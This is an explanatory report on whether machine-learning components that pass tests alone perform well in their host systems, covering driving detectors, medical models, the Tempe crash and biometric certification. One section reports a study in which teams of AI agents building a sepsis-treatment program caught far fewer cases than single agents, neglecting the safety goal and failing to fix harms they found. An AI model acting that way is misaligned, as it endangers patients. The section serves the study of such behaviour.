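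Anyone who can buy or borrow a product can stage a situation and record what it does. Chodowiec, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Apollo, in *Incorporating the Scenario-Based Framework Underpinned by Operational Design Domain*. They defined an operating domain, chose a scenario within it and set pass/fail criteria. The official test with the pedestrian dummy works in much the same way.

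Such tests measure the outcome that matters to people on the road, and testers can run them without the maker's help. But, like the dummy test at night, they don't show which part of the car caused a failure. Varying the scenario narrows the possibilities. If a car stops by day but not by night, the problem is probably in its perception, since darkness doesn't affect the brakes.

### Recording at the component's boundary

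Recording a component's inputs and outputs usually shows whether it caused a failure. If a detector reported a test dummy in time, for example, the error occurred later in the system. The maker can record this data in any product, but outsiders can do so only if the product exposes the data or the maker shares its logs.

Autoware's programs exchange messages that anyone running the software can log. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* recommends measuring how often messages arrive and how long a chain of processing steps takes, mainly where sensor data comes in and where one function passes its results to another. The page gives these rates, among others, from a run in 2023:

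| Message | Observed rate per second |
| --- | --- |
| Objects recognised by a neural network, sent to the next step of perception | 10 |
| Predicted movements of road users, sent to planning | 10 |
| The car's own position, sent to planning | 50 |
| Control commands | 33 |

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres between updates when messages arrive ten times a second. SMIRK's developers required ten images a second, but Autoware reports only observed figures and sets no required values, because the processing speed needed varies with the product and the operating domain. What testers time also depends on the host system. If the tracking program compensates for delays, they time the steps before and after it separately. Otherwise, they time the whole path from sensor to planning.

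Unlike timing, the detector's accuracy can't be measured without ground truth, and a log of its outputs doesn't include the correct answers. Sometimes the user's next action reveals the correct answer, as when a driver brakes for someone the car failed to detect. A respondent to Lewis and colleagues' survey said that such evidence is often the best available, but that systems don't always collect it.

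### Replaying recordings through the model

With labelled recordings, a tester can run the same inputs through every new version of a model. TIER IV's *Evaluate perception* describes a tool that does this for Autoware. The tool plays back a recorded drive and compares the perception software's output with ground truth, so planning and braking don't affect the score. In a sample scenario, TIER IV requires 95% of the comparisons to succeed.

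Replay also lets outsiders compare products from different firms on equal terms. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million images from a London eye-screening programme. The systems flagged between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed a referral, and between 13.5% and 69.5% of those that didn't.

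England's screening programme expects its human graders to flag more than 85% of the cases they should (sensitivity) and to leave more than 80% of the others unflagged (specificity). Six of the eight systems meet the sensitivity standard, but only one of them also meets the specificity standard. The other five may still be useful, because the specificity standard was set for human graders, who have a different role in the host system. Rudnicka and colleagues want the software to sort images before people grade them, so a false alarm would take up a grader's time rather than cause a needless hospital visit.

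Developers who test a model alone therefore need to know what its host requires. MLTE (ML Test and Evaluation), the open-source tool that contains Lewis and colleagues' quality model, requires a team to test the model's basic performance first and then agree further requirements with the people responsible for the host. The team turns these requirements into test cases, each with a metric, a way to measure it and a condition for passing. MLTE's *Negotiation Card*, the form that records the agreement, includes the example of a system that must identify a person's voice in recordings with more than 90% accuracy.

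According to *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024), several teams in one organisation adopted MLTE because many of their models were failing during integration, testing and operation. Users reported that MLTE uncovered more requirements and caught failures before release. The tool's own developers gathered this feedback, so it is weaker evidence than a count of failures before and after adoption.

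Replay has two limitations. The recording doesn't change in response to the model's output, so if that output would have made the car brake, the next image still shows the view from a car that didn't. TIER IV's *perception reproducer* avoids this by using a simulator in which the vehicle can act. Stored data may also differ from what the model would have received at the time.

### Running a model silently beside the live system

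An operator can safely test a model on live data by feeding it the same inputs as the system in use and logging its answers without acting on them. Software engineers call this shadow deployment, and doctors call it a silent trial. The test requires the operator's cooperation because only the operator controls the live data.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at the University of Michigan's hospital of a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. For almost a year, the model scored patients daily, and only the researchers saw the scores. They then extracted the same patients' records from the research database used to develop the model and scored them again.

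| Period | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. The Brier score measures the error in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Both 2020–21 rows use the same patients and model, so the 0.016 difference in AUROC comes from the data feed, though it is not statistically significant. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the feed did more harm than the passage of time, but this is true only of the ranking. Nearly all the worsening in the Brier score occurred between the two years.

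Replaying stored data can favour a different system from the one that predicts best on live data. *Development of a machine learning model* describes forecasts of demand for intensive care beds at a British hospital trust. The existing planning system seemed better than a learned model called CoreML on data extracted afterwards, but CoreML predicted better on live data. A larger model lost more accuracy on live data, partly because it used information from patients' preoperative assessments that was often missing at the time and added to the records later.

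Live running can also expose faults in behaviour. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. Isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, about eight per round of the experiment, which appeared only under live timing. But the isolated tests found every case in which an upgrade made the agent worse at recovering from failures, so silent running is better used alongside them than in their place.

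A silent trial still needs ground truth, and many don't check the model's outputs against it thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the usual accuracy measures, but far fewer reported comparing the model's outputs with what clinicians found on site. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and researchers quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* want to write some and eventually make the trials mandatory.

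The existing system can also distort the ground truth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials allocated rental assistance as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. But 12 people on the list received rental assistance. If the assistance kept some of them housed, the trial counted correct predictions as errors.

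A silent trial cannot show how people or machines would respond to a model's answers, because nobody acts on them. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. The system ran silently on 884 notes over three months, but measuring its effect on staff required a separate experiment, in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without its help. The help cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. Software firms often use a canary release, in which the new model handles a small share of real traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes this as a way to compare quality, delay and cost before a full release.

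### Simulating the rest of the system

In a simulator, the model's outputs can affect what happens next without putting anyone at risk. In software-in-the-loop testing, the product's software runs on an ordinary computer and drives a simulated car. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the product's own computer receives simulated sensor signals, so testers can also check whether the model runs fast enough on it. Outsiders can do software-in-the-loop testing if they have the software, but for hardware-in-the-loop testing they also need the hardware and knowledge of its signals.

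One practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a model may behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on a vehicle's hardware. A software-in-the-loop test of the original model may therefore miss errors that the conversion introduces.

How realistic a simulator must be depends on what is being tested. The practitioners considered some simulators good enough for testing planning but not perception, because reflections and materials look wrong. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four set-ups using a small vehicle with a camera and a lidar: pure software, a real vehicle in simulated surroundings, a mixture of real and simulated surroundings, and fully real tests. The first two oversimplified movement and sensing. The mixture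 made perception more realistic without loss of safety or control.

However, more realistic images do not always make a simulator's test results more accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car is close to the point at which it brakes. Testers should therefore find out which of the simulator's inaccuracies change the result.

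### Injecting errors into the model's output

A tester can measure how much error the host system tolerates by inserting errors into the model's output, as Singh and colleagues propose doing in simulation. Suppose a car approaching a dummy at 50 km/h starts braking at the first message that reports a pedestrian, and normally stops 5 metres short. If the tester deletes that message and some of those that immediately follow, the car stops 1.4 metres further on for each message deleted. It still stops in time after three deletions, but hits the dummy after four.

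Planting errors in the messages requires write access, which usually only the maker has. The method measures the host's tolerance separately from the model's accuracy, so it cannot show how often the model misses four images in a row. Planted errors may also be simpler than real ones, for example if the tester deletes only the camera's report when real fog would impair the lidar too. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* recommends that researchers report how often a discrepancy changes the verdict and how they chose the discrepancies. They should also allow for variation between runs, since a car may sometimes hit the dummy without any planted error.

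The opposite intervention is to replace the model's output with the correct answers. Any failures that remain are due to the rest of the host. SMIRK's two collisions resembled this case, because the component had recognised both pedestrians at the earliest possible moment.

### Exchanging the model, then the host

The most informative test combines two models with two host systems. Both models must fit the same interface, a property that Lewis and colleagues call replaceability.

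The numbers in this example are invented. Detector A misses the pedestrian in 6% of images, scattered at random, while Detector B misses 4%, but in long runs. A hatchback's tracking program keeps tracking a pedestrian through short gaps in detection. A van brakes only after several detections in a row, so every miss restarts the count. The table shows how many times each combination of detector and vehicle fails to stop in 10,000 encounters.

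| | Detector A | Detector B | Effect of changing from A to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatchback | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Van | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Effect of changing from hatchback to van | +40 | +10 | |

The average effect of the model is (10 − 20) / 2 = −5, so B looks slightly better overall. The average effect of the host is (40 + 10) / 2 = 25, so the van is considerably worse. The interaction is the difference between the model's effects in the two hosts:

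interaction = (50 − 70) − (40 − 30) = −30

B increases failures in the hatchback from 30 to 40. If the interaction were zero, B would prevent 20 failures there too, leaving 10.

A component-level standard that allows at most 5% misses would accept B and reject A. That is right for the van but wrong for the hatchback, and no other limit on the miss rate would be right for both. The standard would have to specify the kind of host or also limit the length of runs.

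An interaction matters less if the same model is better in every host. If B had halved the failures in both vehicles, from 30 to 15 and from 70 to 35, the interaction would still be −20, but choosing by the standard would give the right detector for both vehicles.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because each of the four rates adds its own uncertainty. With 10,000 independent encounters per combination, the 95% margin on the interaction is about ±27, so −30 is barely distinguishable from zero. The margin on the extra 10 failures in the hatchback is ±16, so they could be due to chance. With 100,000 encounters per combination, the hatchback margin shrinks to about ±5. Running that many encounters is practical in a simulator but hardly on a test track.

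In their simulated car, Bennaceur and colleagues replaced the original detector with a larger network while keeping the braking program unchanged, and separately changed the braking program while keeping the original detector. Calculating the interaction between the two changes would also require testing the larger network with the new braking program.

To test parts of a real host system, Ötles and colleagues kept their infection model fixed and replaced one group of its live inputs at a time with values from the research database. Replacing patients' medication histories raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain from any group, so these histories were the main weakness of the live data feed. Some of this gain may be unattainable in live use because records took between a day and a week to arrive in the research database.

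### What outside testers need

A tester from outside the firm needs an interface that stays the same from one version to the next, or every update will require a new test program. Investigating failures that occur in use requires logs. The tester also needs to know exactly which version they are testing, and needs permission to test it and publish the results.

A model's name alone does not identify its version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording the whole configuration, including the data transformations the model depends on, because restoring an old model without them may not restore its behaviour. Published tests often omit the version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 35 of the studies reported the model's version, and only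 50 were independent of the manufacturer. Seven of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

A company often decides whether others can test its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, found that evaluations of large general-purpose models were voluntary and that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access.

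Firms may refuse access to protect trade secrets, and hospitals may refuse to release data to protect patients. Rudnicka and colleagues' eye-screening study shows that neither concern has to prevent a test. The vendors submitted working software to a secure server, so they didn't have to disclose how they had trained it. The clinical team removed personal details from the images before uploading them. The researchers stored the human grades separately, so the vendors couldn't fit their software to them.

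Even so, only eight of the 25 invited vendors took part, although they had 15 months to submit their software. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that other vendors may have feared poor results. If so, better technical safeguards would not have persuaded them. A health service could instead refuse to buy a system whose maker declines the test.

### Systems with no separate detector

End-to-end driving systems have no separate pedestrian detector to test, because a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. The system produces no list of pedestrians, so testers cannot count how many the network missed, delete one from the list or install a better detector.

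Testers can still test the whole network. Lambertenghi's comparison included an end-to-end system as well as a modular one, which has separate programs for perception and planning. But replay is less useful for a network that steers. A tester can compare its commands with those of the human driver in the recording, but a different command may also be safe, since there may be several safe ways to pass a cyclist. The recording also doesn't change in response to the network's steering, and a simulator solves that problem only if its images and physics are realistic.

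A developer could train the network to produce a list of pedestrians as an extra output, and a tester could score that list. But the driving commands might not depend on the list, so the network could list every pedestrian correctly and still steer the car into one. A standard could instead treat the whole network as the component and limit how often its commands lead to a collision. This would be close to a host-level standard, because whether a command leads to a collision also depends on the car's brakes and steering.

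## Does a model that passes alone perform well in its host system?

Testing a detector inside its host takes far longer than scoring it on stored data. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring a detector on logged drives took about four minutes, while testing it in a simulated car took three days. Developers therefore have good reason to use the detector's score, as long as it predicts how the car will drive.

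### What a detection score counts

The usual score for a detector is average precision. If testers accept less confident reports, recall (the share of real objects found) rises and precision (the share of reports that are correct) usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over several kinds of object.

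This calculation is the same whether or not the car might hit the object. In a test set with 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, missing a parked car at the far end of the street lowers recall for cars by 0.1 percentage points, and missing a child directly ahead lowers recall for pedestrians by the same amount.

A detector can score well while missing the only object that matters. *EPSM* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction while another comes from the left on a collision course. The detector never detects the other car, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

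Errors in position can have the same effect. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports an experiment that shifted the detected positions of objects near the car. A slight shift improved the simulated driving score by reducing the risk of collision, while moving the objects farther away made the driving worse. The mAP was almost the same in both cases, at 83.2 and 83.3. In another experiment, increasing the detector's delay lowered the driving score but left mAP at 100.

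### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed weighting errors by how much they change the car's plans. They trained a neural network, the planner, to predict where a car will go over the next few seconds from a map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results:

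PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) ), summed over future time steps

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0. Missing a car in a nearby car park barely changes the score, but detecting a nonexistent car directly ahead raises it sharply because the planner then predicts a stop.

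Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. They chose 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. PKL's ranking matched 79% of the 730 answers. The survey is weak evidence about crashes because the workers only watched short animations, and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

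Schreier and colleagues directly tested how detector metrics relate to driving performance. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They ran each detector on 36 simulated routes with the same tracking and planning software. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the driving results, ignoring the sign (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

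| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the paths planned with true and detected objects | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the end points of those paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary scores did better than the two planner-based ones, though Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself. Weighting average precision by closeness to the car raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with the driving score because the weighting favoured cautious cars that completed less of the route.

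These correlations are strong but less precise than they look. With 16 independent detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.852 would run from about 0.62 to 0.95, and two versions of the same detector aren't fully independent. Including half-trained detectors also widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. So a developer choosing between two good detectors can't expect the score to be as informative.

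More recent research supports weighting errors by danger. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation with simulated collision rates was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for their own metric. Their metric checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The same researchers designed and tested the metric, so an independent test would be valuable.

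They also retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that detects objects as an intermediate step, to put more weight on the parts of objects nearest the car. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but its collision rate improved from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer who chose by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. The collisions were between planned paths and recorded traffic, so the result doesn't show how the model would drive once its actions changed the scene.

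Planner-based scores also depend on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only if they come from the same one. The way the host directs a detector can change the result too. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of choosing where in the image to run one detector, on 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each. Running it where a hypothetical object would change the car's decision resulted in the fewest unnecessary hard stops. A metric based on distance and position is therefore more practical for a component-level standard than one that requires every supplier to use the same planner.

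### When the model's errors change its next input

Scores on recordings predict live performance less reliably for models that plan or steer. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. In simulations, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation between recorded and live performance than earlier studies had reported. A metric based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%.

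One likely reason is that steering errors accumulate. If a model steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from an unfamiliar position, where the model may make a larger error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this the snowball effect, which replay cannot show.

The same paper found that better metrics can still rank planners well. It compared published results for eight driving methods on recorded data and in a simulator. A score that multiplies measures of avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with results in the simulator. Eight methods are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

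### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

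| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
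| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had found her in time, but whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and could no longer detect that she was moving across the road. The software also used the label to predict her path, treating a vehicle or bicycle as following its lane and an unknown object as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did.

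When the software finally predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, the software waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms and to let the human operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Immediate braking at that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 30 km/h.

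Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with that system on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down from six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

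Uber's perception software detected an object in the road from 107 metres away, so it would have passed a test of object detection, but it would have failed a test of labelling someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. How much a wrong label matters depends on the host system. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which makes unstable labels less dangerous.

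A better test would cover detection, tracking and path prediction together. A car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, and at that speed it covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. Testers could therefore require the software to predict at least 2.1 seconds ahead that a person will walk into the car's lane. Uber's software predicted this only 1.2 seconds ahead, so it would have failed.

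The test would have revealed the fault only if it included people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had reason to include them, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators occasionally encountered such people. But a team that doesn't account for them in its software may also omit them from its tests. And no test of the perception software would have revealed the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the distracted operator.

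### Doctors who use a model

Like the operator in Tempe, a doctor who uses a model is part of the host system, and a good model does not guarantee a good joint result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Current models are stronger, but the trial shows that a doctor who uses an accurate model may gain little of its accuracy.

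*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

In an invented example of 100 cases, a doctor and a model are both right in 70, only the model is right in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. Alone, the model gets 90 right and the doctor 75. If the doctor sees the model's answers and chooses at random whenever only one of them is right, the pair gets 82.5 right on average. To beat the model, the doctor must overrule it in more of the 5 cases where only the doctor is right than of the 20 where only the model is. Overruling it in 4 of the 5 and 4 of the 20 equals the model's score.

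A model can also have benefits other than accuracy. In Gallifant and colleagues' study of cancer side effects, the model's main measured benefit to staff was saving them time.

### Teams of AI agents

The other parts of a host system may also be AI models. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a file system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one manager agent and eight programmer agents all ran on the same model. They used five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

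In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the 100-patient test set already brings the average cost to $1,445. The researchers measured which goal the agents favoured.

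With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So testing a single agent didn't predict how a team would behave, and neither did testing a team on another task.

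Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they discovered. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to four points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

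This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, and it had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its classifications. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the recommender task. All the models were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may differ.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back into the range of single agents, but only partly closed the recommender gap for Opus 4.6.

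### Improvements that make the system worse

Improving one component can also make the whole system worse. Suppose a detector reports every object as two metres closer than it is, and the braking program adds two metres to compensate. If the supplier corrects the detector, the car will treat every object as two metres farther away than it is.

Adjusting the braking program solves that problem, but sometimes adjustment isn't enough. For example, a car might brake if either of two detectors reports a pedestrian. Detector A misses 6% of pedestrians, all at night, and detector B misses 4%, all in daytime fog, so together they miss nobody. If the supplier replaces A with a copy of B, the new detector misses fewer pedestrians than A did, but the car now misses 4% instead of none. Adjusting the braking program can't fix this, because neither detector now reports the pedestrians in daytime fog that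 A detected.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call such changes "self-defeating improvements" and demonstrate them with real models. In their system, one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use its output to find cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to use it. The table shows the average precision of two kinds of detector, P-RCNN and F-PTNET.

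| Detector | Original distance model | Improved distance model | True distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Perfect distances would have improved all four detectors, but the partial improvement made three of them worse. For cars, this is probably because the new model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, where most of the cars were.

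That doesn't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained P-RCNN only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2 instead of lowering it, but this was still no better than the original system's 34.4.

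People can also adapt to a model's errors. Wu and colleagues cite research on how improving a model can worsen its users' performance. A doctor who has learned when to distrust the old version may trust the new one in cases where it makes new errors.

### When good components add up

Component scores can support a claim about the whole system if testers also measure the rest of the host:

P(host fails) ≤ P(component errs) + P(host fails, given that the component is right)

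For example, if a detector misses 2 pedestrians in 10,000 and the car hits 1 in 10,000 of those it detects correctly, it hits at most 3 in 10,000. The bound is valid even if the errors are related, but three conditions have to hold for it to be useful:

- An "error" must include everything the host needs the component to get right. If the only error is failing to detect an object, the component was right in Tempe and the second term is large.
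- Testers must measure both terms for the same event, such as one encounter with a pedestrian. A miss rate per image is not enough.
- Testers must measure the second term with the actual host, including the people in it. A team of agents that each complete their own module correctly may still build an unsafe program.

Replacing a component safely requires more than a better average score. The new version cannot make the system worse if it meets two conditions. It must be wrong only in cases the old version also got wrong, and the host must never do worse with a right answer than with a wrong one. The copied detector breaks the first condition because it misses people in fog whom the old one found, and the braking program that adds two metres breaks the second. Wu and colleagues suggest training methods that discourage new errors, and tighter rules on the form of a model's output, so that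 a new version disturbs the rest of the system less.

### Using component tests to reject and diagnose

A component test can still save time by ruling out bad candidates. A driving test of each of Schreier and colleagues' 16 detectors would take three days on one graphics processor, or 48 days in total. Scoring them all with the component test takes about an hour, and driving tests of only the best three would then take nine days.

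Component tests also help locate faults, as the logs from Tempe did by showing that detection worked but classification and path prediction failed. Similarly, if an agent ignores a safety problem when it works alone, it needs fixing before anyone blames how its team is organised.

A model's score alone may not show how well its host system will perform. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that a good result on its own safety score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. A poor score can also mislead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car can compensate for some errors by changing its plan as it drives.

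For this reason, it is safer to use a score as a minimum requirement than to rank good models by it. Liao and colleagues list an older driving model, UniAD, with an NDS of 49.8% and a collision rate of 0.610%, more than five times the rate of either SparseDrive version. A minimum NDS of 50%, chosen with hindsight, would have rejected UniAD and accepted both versions of SparseDrive, but choosing between those two would have required a test of how they drive.

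## Which component-level standards already exist?

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the clearest existing pass mark for a learned model on its own. It applies to the fingerprint and face matchers in phones and other login devices. Certification by the alliance, an industry body that promotes logging in without passwords, is voluntary. Other schemes test models just as thoroughly but set no pass mark, or let the firm set it.

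### Fingerprint and face matchers

A supplier often sells the same matcher to many manufacturers. As SecureIDNews' *FIDO launches Biometric Component Certification Program to grade biometric products* explains, certification lets the supplier test it once and show every customer the same independent result. The component consists of the sensor, the software that processes its signal, the software that compares the result with a stored reference, and the part that decides whether to accept the user. A laboratory accredited by the alliance tests it, and the result then counts towards certification of the whole device. There are four levels:

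| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the test of error rates | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Strangers accepted (false accept rate) | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Owners rejected (false reject rate) | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted, for each kind of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval must be below the limit for both strangers and owners. A component exactly at a limit therefore has about a one-in-five chance of passing, compared with one in 20 at 95% confidence. In the alliance's simulation of 298,900 comparisons, the 80% level allows 23 false accepts and the 95% level 17.

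It may seem surprising that 245 people are enough to check a limit of 1 in 10,000. The laboratory stores everyone's samples and later compares each person with every other, which gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches, the upper limit at 80% confidence is

1.61 / 29,890 = 0.0054%

The 1.61 is −ln 0.2, just as the 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05.

However, the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. Suppose one person in 500 has a face that unlocks 10% of other people's phones, and there are no other errors. The false accept rate is then 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. But about 61% of groups of 245 people would include nobody with such a face, and the test would find no errors. When errors do occur, the laboratory uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results to measure how much the error rate varies. It draws whole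 people as well as single transactions, so it partly accounts for errors being concentrated in a few people. With no errors, bootstrapping has no variation to measure, so the alliance uses the formula for independent pairs instead.

The limits seem to depend at least partly on what a test of affordable size can show. With 25 people and no rejections, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.61/25 = 6.4%, just below the 7% allowed. A newer programme covers software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Its stricter level allows 1 false accept in 3,000, and the FIDO Alliance notes that this figure corresponds to a test with 100 people. The limit on rejected owners rose from 3% in a 2017 draft to 5% in 2020, and the lower levels now allow 7%.

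A test with 25 people cannot verify a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. At Levels 1 and 2, the supplier must therefore support that claim with its own data, and the laboratory reviews the supplier's report and checks that it is consistent with the laboratory's results. One passage in the requirements contradicts the table by giving the limit as 1 in 10,000 at Level 2 and only 1% at Level 1+. The table must be right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, and even a test with no false accepts would give an upper limit of 0.54%.

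The alliance also requires the supplier to write an "allowed integration document" that tells manufacturers how they may install the component, such as how thick the glass over the sensor may be. The laboratory tests a range of the permitted configurations and checks that nothing else in the document would harm performance. The document resembles the list of assumptions for a safety element out of context, except that an independent tester checks it before a manufacturer relies on it.

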